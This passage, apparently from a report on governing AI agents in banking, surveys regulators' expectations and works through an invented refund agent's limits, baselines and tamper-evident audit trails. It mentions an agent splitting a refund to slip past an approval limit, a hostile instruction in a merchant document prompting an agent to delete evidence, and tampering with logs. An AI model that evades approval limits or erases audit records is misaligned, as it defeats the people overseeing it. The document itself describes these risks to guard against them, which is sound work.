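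Three weeks before the OCC published its framework, Reuters reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning banks about agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The agencies asked what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can clearly track and audit agents' decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an autonomous system down.

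The regulators questioned large, mid-size and smaller banks, in writing and in conversation. They were still gathering information and were not yet telling banks what to do. The report relies on unnamed people, only two or three for most of these details, and all three agencies declined to comment. According to the report, the inquiries centred on agents in areas such as cybersecurity, so examiners may not have asked the same questions about customer refunds.

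Still, the questions address largely the same topics as the OCC's framework, and they apply to banks that the framework does not cover. The invented bank could show an examiner its approval rule for refunds above $500, but a quarterly stability report would be a poor answer if the examiner asked how it tracks the agent's decisions.

### Britain

The Prudential Regulation Authority's Supervisory Statement 1/23 took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, which are mostly the larger ones. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and the limits or other measures a bank applies when a model performs poorly.

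The British definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs. The statement could therefore apply to the dispute agent because of its refund decisions or letters. The statement is not a rule, but the authority's binding rules require every bank to have effective risk management systems, and supervisors can rely on those rules if they find an agent badly controlled.

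The FCA published a good-practice report on 19 October 2026. Such reports give firms examples and do not create rules. The FCA's binding requirements are in its rulebook, above all in the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether customers get them. The Duty would require a British bank to notice if its agent began to refuse valid claims. It would be much less useful for catching a credit posted before approval, because the customer's outcome is the same either way.

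British authorities intend to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements, according to people who spoke to Reuters. This fits the view of most firms at the Bank of England's roundtables.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Duties for these systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. They would apply to an agent that assessed individuals' loan applications, but not to the dispute agent, which does not judge whether anyone can repay a loan.

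The Act treats a bank that uses a high-risk system as meeting its duty to monitor the system's operation if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. A bank that develops such a system can use its existing governance to satisfy much of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but it must still provide for risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank that builds its own lending agent therefore has more specific monitoring duties than one that buys the same agent from a supplier.

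For agents outside the high-risk category, EU banks remain subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a binding law that has applied since January 2025 and requires them to manage technology risk and report major incidents. In July 2026 the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. A Reuters source said supervisors were also asking euro-zone banks to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Khaleej Times reported that significant gaps remained at some firms.

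### International recommendations and Singapore

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published 12 sound practices for AI on 15 October 2026. The FSB cannot impose rules on banks, but national regulators often draw on its work. Four practices cover firm-wide governance, and the other eight cover managing AI risk from a system's inception to its retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

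In July the FSB advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It has since dropped that advice and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The correction is sensible because a manager can usually rely on an employee's record of good work, but the dispute agent's record becomes a less reliable guide if its language model is replaced, which may happen overnight. The FSB also notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

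Singapore has gone further towards general AI guidelines that explicitly cover agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once the guidelines are final. Breaking a guideline in Singapore is not an offence, but the authority can consider this when judging how risky a firm is.

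### Whether agents need rules of their own

*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says the US agencies have signalled that AI is progressing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks must still face the risks. The agencies' view has some merit. The 2011 guidance stayed in force for 15 years, and by the end banks were applying it to systems that nobody could have had in mind when it was written. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment.

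A rule for agents would also need a definition, which could easily cover the wrong systems. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A rule aimed at advanced AI could miss the simple agent while burdening the drafting tool. Caution also carries risks, and the FSB warns that firms that do not adopt AI may become less competitive and less able to detect cyber threats.

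A contributor to American Banker thinks the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but took a risk by not replacing it. Examiners would still ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents, the contributor argues, and the bank would have to guess what answer was good enough. The OCC's framework has since partly met this objection, because banks can now read what examiners may consider. But the OCC's framework sets no minimum standard, so a bank still cannot tell whether a monthly comparison of an agent's behaviour with its baseline would satisfy its examiner.

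Some politicians want more than guidance. State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, and they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. Her main concern is cyber risk, but the point applies to agents generally. Without a specific rule, criticism from an examiner is the main way to make a bank fix weak monitoring before anyone is harmed. If regulators write no rules for agents and also restrict that criticism, they leave much of the decision about how to monitor agents to the banks.

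Only about half of full respondents to the British survey reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems, which gives some reason to doubt that general expectations are enough. This evidence is inconclusive because many of those firms are not banks and fall outside Supervisory Statement 1/23.

The objection about speed is much stronger against some rules than others. A rule on how to validate an agent could be out of date within a year, but a requirement that a bank be able to stop an agent and afterwards establish what it did would depend very little on the agent's model. US examiners already ask about both.

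The case for a binding duty to monitor is much stronger when an agent's drift harms customers rather than the bank. If the dispute agent starts to refuse valid claims, the bank saves money and many customers will give up without complaining, so the bank has little financial incentive to look for the problem. The bank has good reason to investigate an agent that becomes too generous, even without a rule, because it is losing its own money.

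## Defining approved behaviour and measuring a baseline

A bank can tell that an agent's behaviour has changed only if the bank has recorded the behaviour it approved. For the invented dispute agent, this record must include limits that apply to every run, such as requiring approval before any refund above $500. It must also include rates measured over thousands of runs, such as the share of cases the agent decides without opening the merchant's evidence (0.5%).

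### Writing limits that can be tested

The OCC suggests that banks define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms. A statement of purpose such as "Resolves card disputes fairly and promptly" would not meet this standard, because two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a given run complied. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC also suggests separating what the agent may do alone from what calls for review, approval, abstention or escalation. Morrison Foerster add that the bank may record what the agent is not designed to do, who or what may start it, and when the bank might have to suspend it.

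The limits for the invented dispute agent might look like this:

| Limit | What the bank approved | A run breaks the limit if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Eight listed tools | The agent calls any other tool, for example to change an address |
| Data | Records of the customer who made the claim | The agent opens another customer's record |
| Amount | Refunds up to the size of the disputed payment | The credits on the claim add up to more |
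| Approval | A person approves refunds above $500 per claim | The credits pass $500 without an approval for that claim and amount |
| Order | Approval, then credit, then letter | A credit precedes its approval, or a letter announces a credit that the agent has not posted |
| Handover | People decide claims that involve identity theft or a threat to sue | The agent decides such a claim itself |

If the approval limit were worded to apply to each credit instead of each claim, the agent could settle a $640 claim with two $320 credits without approval. It might do this with no aim of evading the rule, just to finish the task after the payment system rejected a single $640 credit. To enforce a limit per claim, the payment system has to add up the credits on each claim, because checking them one at a time would let both credits through.

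The handover limit is the hardest to test because a person or a model has to read a claim to recognise a threat to sue, whereas simple software can compare two customer numbers. The bank can test the agent on prepared claims with known answers, and staff can read a sample of live claims, but neither check can establish that every run stayed within the limit. Szpruch and colleagues would treat any control that software cannot evaluate by a fixed rule as non-binding, and would require the bank to account explicitly for the remaining risk.

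If a supplier operates the agent, Mayer Brown advise writing the same limits into the contract and keeping the contract consistent with the bank's inventory. Otherwise the supplier could add a function that its contract allows but the bank never approved.

### Capabilities, states and permitted moves

Szpruch and colleagues turn limits like these into a structure that software can follow. They first divide the agent's work into capabilities, the bounded sets of actions in the risk function's catalogue. Each catalogue entry has a version number and specifies the capability's authority (which tools and resources it may use, and to what extent), its constraints and the required evidence.

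One entry for the invented bank could be "post a dispute credit". Its authority covers one tool, which can add money to the claimant's account but not withdraw it. Its constraints cover amount, approval and order. Its evidence includes tests with missing, expired and mismatched approvals, and a running count of credits that the payment system rejected. Four more entries would cover reading the case records, consulting the evidence and policy, requesting approval, and writing to the customer.

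If the bank later builds an agent that refunds overdraft fees, it can reuse the entry for posting credits, adapted to fees. The validators then concentrate on whether the new use brings more autonomy, stronger permissions, greater harm from a failure, wider exposure to outside inputs, or errors that are harder to reverse. Szpruch and colleagues expect the number of capabilities to grow much more slowly than the number of uses, which would make this less work than validating every agent from scratch, but they offer no data for this. They concede that capabilities can interact in ways that separate tests miss. For example, the posting capability could pass all its own tests and still pay a false claim that the reading capability had misunderstood.

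The next step is to define the states a case can be in, using only the facts that matter for control. For each state the bank then lists the permitted actions and the state that each one leads to. Szpruch and colleagues write this as a function

δ: S × Π → S

where S is the set of states, Π is the set of actions, and δ gives the next state for each permitted combination. An action that the bank has not listed for a state is unavailable there. In their credit-memo illustration, a finished draft sits in a state that has no "release" action. A logged human approval moves it to another state, and only from there can the agent release the memo.

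For the invented dispute agent, the scheme could have eight states:

| State | Facts on record | Permitted moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Claim number and customer | Read the claim, transaction and account in any order, which leads to Read |
| Read | All three records match the customer | Open the merchant's evidence (optional); look up the policy, which leads to Ready |
| Ready | Version of the refund policy | Open the evidence (optional); refuse the claim (Decided); propose up to $500 (Cleared); request approval for more (Waiting) |
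| Waiting | Amount requested | None for the agent; a person approves (Cleared) or declines (With a person) |
| Cleared | A total of $500 or less, or a matching approval | Post the credit (Decided) |
| Decided | Credit posted or claim refused | Write the matching letter (Closed) |
| Closed | Letter sent | None |
| With a person | Reason for the handover | None for the agent |

The agent may also hand over a case from Open, Read or Ready, and it may repeat a lookup. If the software enforces this scheme during the run, the agent cannot post the $640 credit before approval, because neither Ready nor Waiting includes that move.

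The scheme also makes testing more manageable. The agent can read the three records in six orders, with three options for the evidence (before the policy, after it or not at all) and three outcomes (a small refund, a large approved refund or a refusal). That makes 54 complete routes without repeats or handovers, compared with nearly 17 million sequences without such limits. The bank can test all 54 before launch, though not with every wording a customer might use.

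In the published scheme's credit-memo illustration, a single yes-or-no marker called "Verified" records both that a calculator has confirmed the financial ratios and that a person has approved the memo. The order of states keeps the two apart there, but a bank that copied the marker into a looser workflow could mistake a correct calculation for permission. The dispute agent should have a separate field for approval. Szpruch and colleagues also use a score between 0 and 1 for how well the current task aligns with verified knowledge. This is much harder to put into practice than a fact such as "approval recorded", because they give no general method for calculating the score. They also rule out language-model judges as the main control for high-stakes decisions, so the bank would have to find some other measure.

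A run can end without a decision in two ways. In an escalation, the agent has a proposed answer but cannot confirm it with enough confidence. In an abstention, the agent reaches its step limit without a confirmed answer or even a candidate. A person must finish the case either way, but has less to work from after an abstention. The bank should count the two separately, because more abstentions may mean that claims have become harder or the step limit is too low, while more escalations may point to worse data or a change in the model.

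The scheme makes reviewing the merchant's evidence optional. The bank could make that step compulsory, and probably should whenever a merchant has sent evidence. But if the bank fixes every step, it has built an ordinary workflow program and lost the flexibility it wanted from an agent. It has to monitor any choices it leaves to the agent by tracking how often the agent makes each one.

### Rating the agent by what it may do

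How much control an agent needs depends mainly on the harm it could do. Morrison Foerster list nine factors that a bank may consider under the OCC's framework. Applied to the invented agent, they might give these ratings:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequence of decisions | High | The agent decides whether customers get their money back |
| Reversibility | Medium | The bank can reverse a credit but cannot unsend a letter |
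| Customer and financial impact | High | Single refunds are small, but the agent handles 2,000 cases a day |
| Autonomy | High | Nobody approves refunds of $500 or less |
| Data sensitivity | High | The agent reads accounts and card payments |
| Explainability | Medium | Records show what the agent did, but not reliably why |
| Provenance | Medium | An outside company supplies the language model |
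| Permission scope | High | The agent posts credits and writes to customers |
| Interdependencies | Medium | Other teams run the payment, mail and policy systems |

The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig, so the bank has to use judgement to turn these ratings into a tier. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the OCC's four illustrative tiers, with Tier 1 as the most critical. Four versions of the invented agent, all using the same language model, could fall into four different tiers:

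| OCC tier | Profile | Version of the invented agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data, no direct action, full human control | Answers staff questions about the refund policy |
| 3, moderate | Decision support with mandatory human approval, limited data sensitivity, reversible | Summarises claims without names or account numbers |
| 2, high | Direct action or influential advice, active human monitoring, moderate to high impact | Reads full accounts and recommends a decision, but staff post every credit |
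| 1, critical | Direct action, little or no reversibility, high impact, partly or fully autonomous | Posts credits up to $500 alone |

The bank should probably start the agent in the bottom row at Tier 1. If the agent wrongly paid $500 on every case, it would pay out $1 million a day without needing any approval, and the OCC's examples of Tier 1 include an autonomous payment agent. Card operations could argue for Tier 2, since the bank can reverse most credits and staff could watch the agent at work. But the bank should probably move the agent to Tier 2 only after showing that the people who monitor small refunds can stop them in time.

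In the OCC's examples, permissions also affect the tier. Crowell & Moring reports that general code assistance is in Tier 4, but code assistance for changes to internal code or data access is in Tier 2. A bank that classified tools by product name alone would put both in the same tier.

Szpruch and colleagues also use four tiers but number them in the opposite order, so their Tier 4 is critical. A bank that uses both schemes should write "critical" in its inventory instead of a number. Szpruch and colleagues' factors also include how often the agent is used and how open it is to outside inputs. The nine factors do not explicitly include volume, although it accounts for most of the money that the dispute agent puts at risk.

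A single tier for the whole agent also hides differences between its actions. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for cybersecurity managers, recommends setting autonomy separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Under this method, the dispute agent could read records and spend up to $500 per claim without approval, would need approval to spend more, and could not delete anything. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a companion piece, adds an accountable person and an expiry date to each decision, so that permissions lapse unless someone renews them.

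The guide suggests reconsidering an agent's autonomy, for example after people have had to undo two of its actions in a quarter. That threshold would suit an agent that rarely acts, but the dispute agent handles about 180,000 cases a quarter and would pass it almost immediately. The bank should instead use the rate of undone actions.

### Deciding what counts as a new version

The bank approves a combination of parts, so it should give the combination one release number. For the example agent, "release 7" would identify the language model and its settings, the instructions, the tools and their permissions, the refund policy and other documents the agent can search, and thresholds such as the $500 limit. The release should also include the orchestration, because changing it can alter the permitted moves. If each team numbers only its own part, an investigator may find several version numbers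 but no record of which versions were in use together.

Szpruch and colleagues want changes to the model, tools, instructions or memory to trigger a review, along with wider authority, signs of drift and incidents. The business unit proposes the change and reruns the required tests, and the risk function approves the results. They do not specify how much testing each change needs. The invented bank could use this schedule:

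| Change | What the bank repeats |
| --- | --- |
| Language model, including a supplier's update | All tests and the live baseline |
| Instructions | All tests, and the live baseline if the results move |
| New tool or wider permission | The tier rating, tests of every route that uses the tool, and the live baseline |
| Refund policy or other documents | Tests of affected claims, plus a sample of claims that should come out as before |
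| Threshold | Tests just below, at and just above the new value, and the tier rating |
| No known change, but an alarm or incident | All tests on the current release |

A reworded instruction needs the full set of tests because it may affect behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, a new sentence about polite letters might also make the agent more willing to believe the customer. Changes to the documents the agent reads are harder to manage, since staff who edit the refund policy may not realise they are also changing the agent. The agent should therefore read only from a released copy of the policy, not from the page that staff are editing.

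The bank also depends on its supplier to report model changes. If the supplier updates a model without changing its name, the bank's records will still show release 7 even though the agent is different. A contract can require the supplier to give notice, and the bank can run a fixed set of test claims every day to look for unreported changes.

### Measuring the baseline

The baseline should come from both prepared and live claims. Prepared claims have known answers and stay the same, so the bank can run them on two releases of the agent and attribute consistent differences to the agent. The bank should run each prepared claim several times, because the agent may take different steps each time. Live claims show the real mix of customers and merchants, including unusual cases that testers would not think of.

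Szpruch and colleagues suggest measuring run length, loops and retries, unexpected sequences, escalations, and near misses, where the agent almost breaks a limit. For the dispute agent, the bank would also record how often the agent grants refunds, opens the merchant's evidence and requests approval for each type of claim.

Rare behaviour needs a large sample. The usual formula for the number of cases is

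n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where *p* is the expected rate, *e* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure the 0.5% of cases without evidence to within 0.1 percentage point, the bank needs

1.96² × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001² ≈ 19,100 cases

or about ten days of the invented agent's work. The bank would expect to find about 96 cases without evidence in that sample. A single day would yield about ten, with a margin of roughly 0.3 percentage point either way, which is too imprecise to serve as a baseline. Halving the margin to 0.05 point would quadruple the sample and take 38 days.

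A set of 500 prepared claims is far too small for this purpose because it would produce only two or three such cases per pass. Running every claim 38 times would give 19,000 runs but still only 500 different claims. Live cases may also resemble each other. If claims arrive in groups of 20 from the same merchant and the correlation within each group is 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles, because each group adds less information than 20 unrelated claims would.

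Measuring a separate baseline for each type of claim takes even longer. Suppose claims about cancelled events make up 10% of the invented bank's cases, or 200 a day, and the agent decides 1.4% of them without evidence. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take 265 days, while measuring it to within 0.5 points would take 11. The bank will usually have to accept wider margins for individual types of claim.

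Frequent releases cause a similar problem. A bank that rewords the agent's instructions every week never completes a ten-day baseline for any release. It can combine small changes into fewer releases, or use a five-day baseline and accept a margin of 0.14 points.

Even a large sample cannot show that an action never happens. If the agent changed no addresses in 19,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,300 at 95% confidence, or one address change every three days. To rule out address changes, the bank has to withhold the tool that makes them.

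Before launch, the bank can collect live data by giving the agent copies of real claims while staff make the actual decisions. The software records the credits and letters the agent would have issued, without issuing them. This protects customers, but it shows little about what the agent does after a person answers its approval requests or a payment fails. The bank should therefore measure again in the first weeks after launch, while supervising the agent more closely than it plans to later.

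### Baselines from a bad or unusual period

A large sample measures the agent's behaviour precisely, whether or not that behaviour is acceptable. Suppose a mistake in the instructions had made the invented agent skip the evidence in 1.5% of cases from its first day. The bank would record 1.5% as normal, see no drift while the mistake remained, and get an alarm when somebody corrected the mistake.

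People therefore have to examine the baseline cases before the bank adopts the rate. Staff could feasibly read all 96 or so cases without evidence to see whether the merchants had sent anything useful. To check for other errors, they could decide a random sample of 300 cases again without seeing the agent's answers. If they found no wrong decisions, the bank could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. But 1% is still 20 cases a day, so this check would catch a badly faulty baseline but could miss smaller faults.

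Automatically replacing the baseline with the latest month's figures is also risky because it can hide gradual drift. If the share of cases without evidence grew by a tenth each month, it would rise from 0.5% to 0.55% in the first month, which chance could easily explain, but would reach almost 1.6% after a year. The bank should keep the approved baseline fixed, compare every month with it, and replace it only through the same approval process as a new release.

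Seasonal variation can make a sound baseline misleading. Ten days may include one weekend or two, so two full weeks would be better. With 28,000 cases, they would also reduce the margin to about 0.08 points. Waiting a full year would cover every season, but the bank would probably have changed the model by then.

Often only the mix of claims changes with the season, and the bank can adjust for that. In the invented figures, the agent decides 1.4% of cancelled-event claims and 0.4% of all others without evidence. When event claims make up 10% of the total, the overall rate is 0.5%. If they rise to 40% in the summer, the overall rate rises to 0.8%, although the agent treats each type as before. An analyst who applies the summer rates for each type to the baseline mix gets 0.5% again and can see that the agent has not changed.

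This adjustment fails when the claims within a type change, for example if more of December's missing-parcel claims are dishonest. The prepared claims help here because they are the same in every season. If the agent still handles them as it did at approval but its live rates have moved, a change in the live claims is the more likely cause, unless the prepared set lacks the kind of claim that the agent now treats differently.

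## Building an audit trail that can serve as evidence

An audit trail is a protected record that lets an outsider, such as an examiner, an auditor or a court, establish what an agent did, under what authority and on what information. Staff who monitor the agent compare rates over thousands of runs, but an outsider usually asks about one case and has no reason to take the bank's word for what happened.

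The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) says an organisation should be able to establish what the system received and produced in such a case, who reviewed the output, what changed afterwards, and which system was in force at the time. It warns that organisations may settle for documentation that "cannot answer the single-case question". The invented bank could have thorough test results and a long policy on its dispute agent, and still be unable to explain why one customer received $640.

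### What each record contains

The bank should keep a record of every tool call. Szpruch and colleagues attach several facts to each step: the version of the capability, the scope of the tool, the score and threshold of each check, the authorisation decision, and any approval or containment action. Greenberg Traurig advise banks to preserve the inputs, sources, overrides and system changes as well. For the call that posts the $640 credit, the record might look like this:

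| Field | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Case and step | Case D-1047, call 7 |
| Agent | Dispute agent, release 7, under its own user account |
| Authority | Capability "post a dispute credit", version 3, with approval A-388 |
| What the agent had read | Copies of the claim, payment, account, merchant's evidence and policy |
| Tool call | Post $640 to the customer's account, reference D-1047-7 |
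| Result | Accepted as ledger entry L-90417 |
| Checks | Credits do not exceed the disputed payment: passed. Approval matches claim and amount: passed. Limit in force: $500 |
| Human approval | A-388, for $640, by a named employee who had signed in |
| Time | Request at 14:32:05, answer at 14:32:06 |

The release number identifies the exact model, instructions and tools, so the record need not repeat them. The record should include the limit in force at the time because the bank may later change it. An auditor who knew only the current limit of, say, $800 might conclude that the refund had never needed approval.

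The authority field matters most when no person reviewed the case. IBM's *Building trustworthy AI agents for compliance* describes a hypothetical agent that reverses a software release at 2 a.m. Two months later, an auditor asks who authorised this, and the team lead can name only the AI. The bank would face the same problem with every $90 refund its dispute agent makes. The record for these refunds should identify the catalogue entry that gave the agent advance authority to post up to $500, and the person who approved that entry.

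IBM also notes that it can be hard to tell which agent took an action when several work together. If the dispute agent shared a user account with a second agent that refunds fees, the ledger would show the same user for both. *Control 2.6*, part of an online guide to governing agents built on Microsoft's software at financial firms, calls for each agent in the inventory to have its own identity, which avoids this ambiguity.

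The bank should store copies of what the agent read rather than links, because the linked content may change. An account balance changes daily, and a merchant may replace a file. Each copy should match what the agent received. If software cut a 30-page document to its first ten pages before passing it to the model, storing the full document would mislead an investigator about what the agent had read.

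Finally, the software that carries out the tool calls, not the model, should write these records as part of making each call. If the model were instructed to log each step, logging would depend on the model following that instruction. For a credit, the software should write one record before sending the request and another after receiving the answer. If the system crashes between the two, staff will see from the first record that they need to check whether the money moved.

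### One refund from claim to ledger

Suppose the customer ordered a desk for $640 and claims that it never came. The bank's systems record the case as follows:

| Time | System that wrote the record | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:01:10 | Tool software | Call 1: the claim in the customer's words |
| 14:01:12 | Tool software | Call 2: the card payment of $640 |
| 14:01:13 | Tool software | Call 3: the customer's account and address |
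| 14:01:20 | Tool software | Call 4: the merchant's delivery confirmation |
| 14:01:24 | Tool software | Call 5: the refund policy in release 7 |
| 14:02:03 | Tool software | Call 6: request for approval of $640 |
| 14:31:40 | Approval system | Approval A-388 for $640 on this claim |
| 14:32:05 | Tool software | Call 7: request to post $640 under A-388 |
| 14:32:06 | Ledger | Entry L-90417: $640 to the customer, reference D-1047-7 |
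| 14:32:06 | Tool software | Call 7: answer from the ledger |
| 14:32:30 | Tool software | Call 8: the letter to the customer |

Four months later the merchant complains that the bank ignored its proof of delivery. An investigator uses the reference in the ledger entry to find call 7, and from that call finds the approval and the earlier calls.

Call 4 shows that the agent opened the delivery confirmation about 31 minutes before it posted the credit. The delivery postcode in the stored copy differs from the one in the customer's address in call 3. The bank's policy, invented for this example, treats a parcel delivered to the wrong address as undelivered, so the records support the refund. If the postcodes had matched, the records would have supported the merchant.

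The record of an approval has to come from the approval system, not from the agent's account, which may rest on something someone wrote in a conversation. The bank should also record what the approving employee saw and for how long. Greenberg Traurig note that approvals at high volume may undermine oversight. If an employee approved a refund after a three-line summary was on screen for eight seconds, the record proves the approval but is weak evidence that anyone checked the refund.

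The reference number also protects against double payment. Suppose the ledger posts the credit but its response is lost, so the agent tries again. If both requests carry reference D-1047-7, the ledger can recognise the second as a repeat and return the existing entry. The audit trail would then show two requests and one credit. Without a shared reference, the customer might be credited twice, for a total of $1,280, and an investigator could not easily tell a repeated request from a second refund.

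### What tracing standards cover

Many engineers already use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to record how requests pass through large computer systems. A "trace" covers one request from start to finish and consists of "spans". Each span covers one operation and records when it started, when it ended and which larger operation it belongs to. Szpruch and colleagues map one agent run to one trace and each tool call to a span. They record checks, authorisation decisions and approvals as events or labels attached to the spans.

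This gives the bank a common format across suppliers and a way to connect the steps of a case. The standard does not determine who must approve a $640 refund or whether a given employee had the authority to approve it, so Szpruch and colleagues add their own labels for capabilities, permissions and approvals. The standard also does not protect the records or set how long a bank keeps them.

Tracing also serves a different purpose from an audit trail. Engineers use traces to find slow or broken services, so they often keep only a sample and may let the software discard records when it is overloaded. Each day, the invented bank's agent decides ten cases without the merchant's evidence. If the bank kept one run in ten, it would retain on average one of those cases. That may be enough to diagnose a slow database, but the bank could not answer complaints about the other nine. The bank can sample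 its engineering traces as it likes if it also writes a complete, separate audit record and uses the same case number in both.

A supplier's monitoring screen can have similar gaps. According to *Control 2.6*, as of May 2026 Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, offered up to 180 days of analytics but only the last 28 days of transcripts. A US card issuer may take up to 90 days to resolve a written billing dispute, so a bank that relied on those transcripts could lose them while the dispute was still open.

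### Protecting the records

A record is weak evidence if the people whose work it documents can change it without anyone noticing. An audit trail therefore needs both tamper-resistance, which makes records hard to alter, and tamper-evidence, which lets a third party detect an alteration. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, draws this distinction in its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*.

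Write-once storage resists tampering by accepting new records but blocking changes and deletions until a set date. This stops tampering by ordinary users and most accidental changes. It may not stop an administrator who controls the storage system, and it does not help an outsider check whether a copy matches the original.

A hash chain provides tamper-evidence. A hash function turns any text into a short value, or fingerprint, and in a good one even a tiny change to the text gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together:

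hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here *rᵢ* is the new record, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it.

A toy function shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 31, add the time in the new record as a plain number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The first record has no predecessor, so its previous fingerprint is 0. Suppose that in another case a fault let the agent post a credit at 10:15, before a person approved it at 10:31:

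| Record | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Approval requested, 10:02 | 0 × 31 + 1002 = 1002 | 5 |
| 2. Credit posted, 10:15 | 5 × 31 + 1015 = 1170 | 173 |
| 3. Approval given, 10:31 | 173 × 31 + 1031 = 6394 | 412 |

Someone who wants to hide the fault could change the time of the credit to 10:45. The second record would then give 203, which does not match the stored 173. If they replace 173 with 203, the third record gives 345 instead of the stored 412. If they replace that too, the chain is consistent again. But an auditor who received the value 412 on the day of the refund can detect the change, because the new chain ends in 345.

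The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could quickly find another false time that gives the right result. Real systems commonly use SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results and works on the whole record, not just the time. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. *Article 14 at runtime* recommends such chains for linking an agent's identity, action, decision and evidence. It is a post on Futurium, the European Commission's discussion platform, and does not represent the Commission's view.

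The protection depends on someone else holding a copy of the latest fingerprint. FINOS suggests publishing fingerprints to a log that nobody can rewrite, or signing segments of the chain. Sending fingerprints more often leaves fewer records exposed. If the invented bank sent one to its auditors once a day, an insider could rewrite up to 16,000 records before the next was sent. Sending one every minute would reduce that to about 11, assuming the agent worked evenly around the clock.

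The bank should also keep a full copy of the records where the agent cannot access it, because a fingerprint can show that a record has changed but cannot restore it. The agent's account should only be able to add records to the audit trail through the tool software, not read or delete them. Otherwise, a hostile instruction hidden in a merchant's document could lead the agent to delete the evidence or copy out other customers' data.

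The same separation applies to people. Card operations runs the agent, so it should not administer the store that holds the evidence of its behaviour. FINOS also calls for segregation of duties. But Szpruch and colleagues propose a division of work that leaves both the logs and the agent's tool permissions with security and operations staff. One administrator could then widen a permission, let the agent use it and delete the record of both. The bank can reduce this risk by giving permission changes and log storage to different people, and by having internal audit hold the fingerprints.

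### What a hash chain cannot prove

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the records since an independent party received a fingerprint, but the records could still have been incomplete or false when they were made.

Suppose a programmer adds a new way to post credits and forgets to connect it to the audit software. The agent posts 30 credits by this route and the software writes no records of them. Every fingerprint still matches. Numbering the records would not reveal the gap, because the software numbers only the records it writes.

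The bank can find such gaps by comparing the audit trail with a source that the agent's software does not control. For credits, the best source is the ledger. If the ledger contains 1,430 credits from the agent's account on one day and the audit trail contains 1,400, staff know that 30 are missing and can identify them by their references. A letter service can provide a similar count of letters. Reading a customer's account leaves no trace in the ledger, so the account system has to keep its own list of who opened which record.

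The chain also cannot detect content that was false when it was recorded. If the clock on the tool software runs 20 minutes slow, the chain preserves the wrong times. The bank can check them against the ledger's times, which come from another clock. Nor does the chain identify who wrote a record. For that, each system has to sign its records with a secret key, and the signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of the key.

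A forger can also delete records from the end of a chain. If the third record in the toy example, which holds the late approval, is deleted, the fingerprints 5 and 173 still match their records. An auditor would notice the deletion if they held 412, but not if they last received a fingerprint before the third record existed.

FINOS points out that logs which only the operator can produce or vouch for formally meet the AI Act's record-keeping duty but weaken its purpose. It wants the bank, an auditor or an authority to be able to verify records without privileged access to the supplier's systems. This is a reasonable aim for any agent, but a bank that buys one from a supplier will probably have to negotiate for it in the contract.

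### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

Banks can often establish from records what happened when an agent made a decision (reconstruct it), even when they cannot run the agent again and get the same result (reproduce it). They are used to doing both with a credit score.

Running an agent again may not show what it did the first time, because it may take different steps. IBM says an auditor may ask about an event up to 12 months later, when the agent and its model may no longer exist. If an outside company supplies the model, the bank may be unable to keep an old version running.

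Rerunning a case can also mislead. Suppose the agent skips the merchant's evidence in 1.5% of runs on a certain kind of claim, and did so in the case under investigation. If staff run the claim 20 times, there is a 74% chance (0.985²⁰) that the agent opens the evidence every time. They might conclude that the original record is wrong or that the agent has no such fault. They would need about 200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

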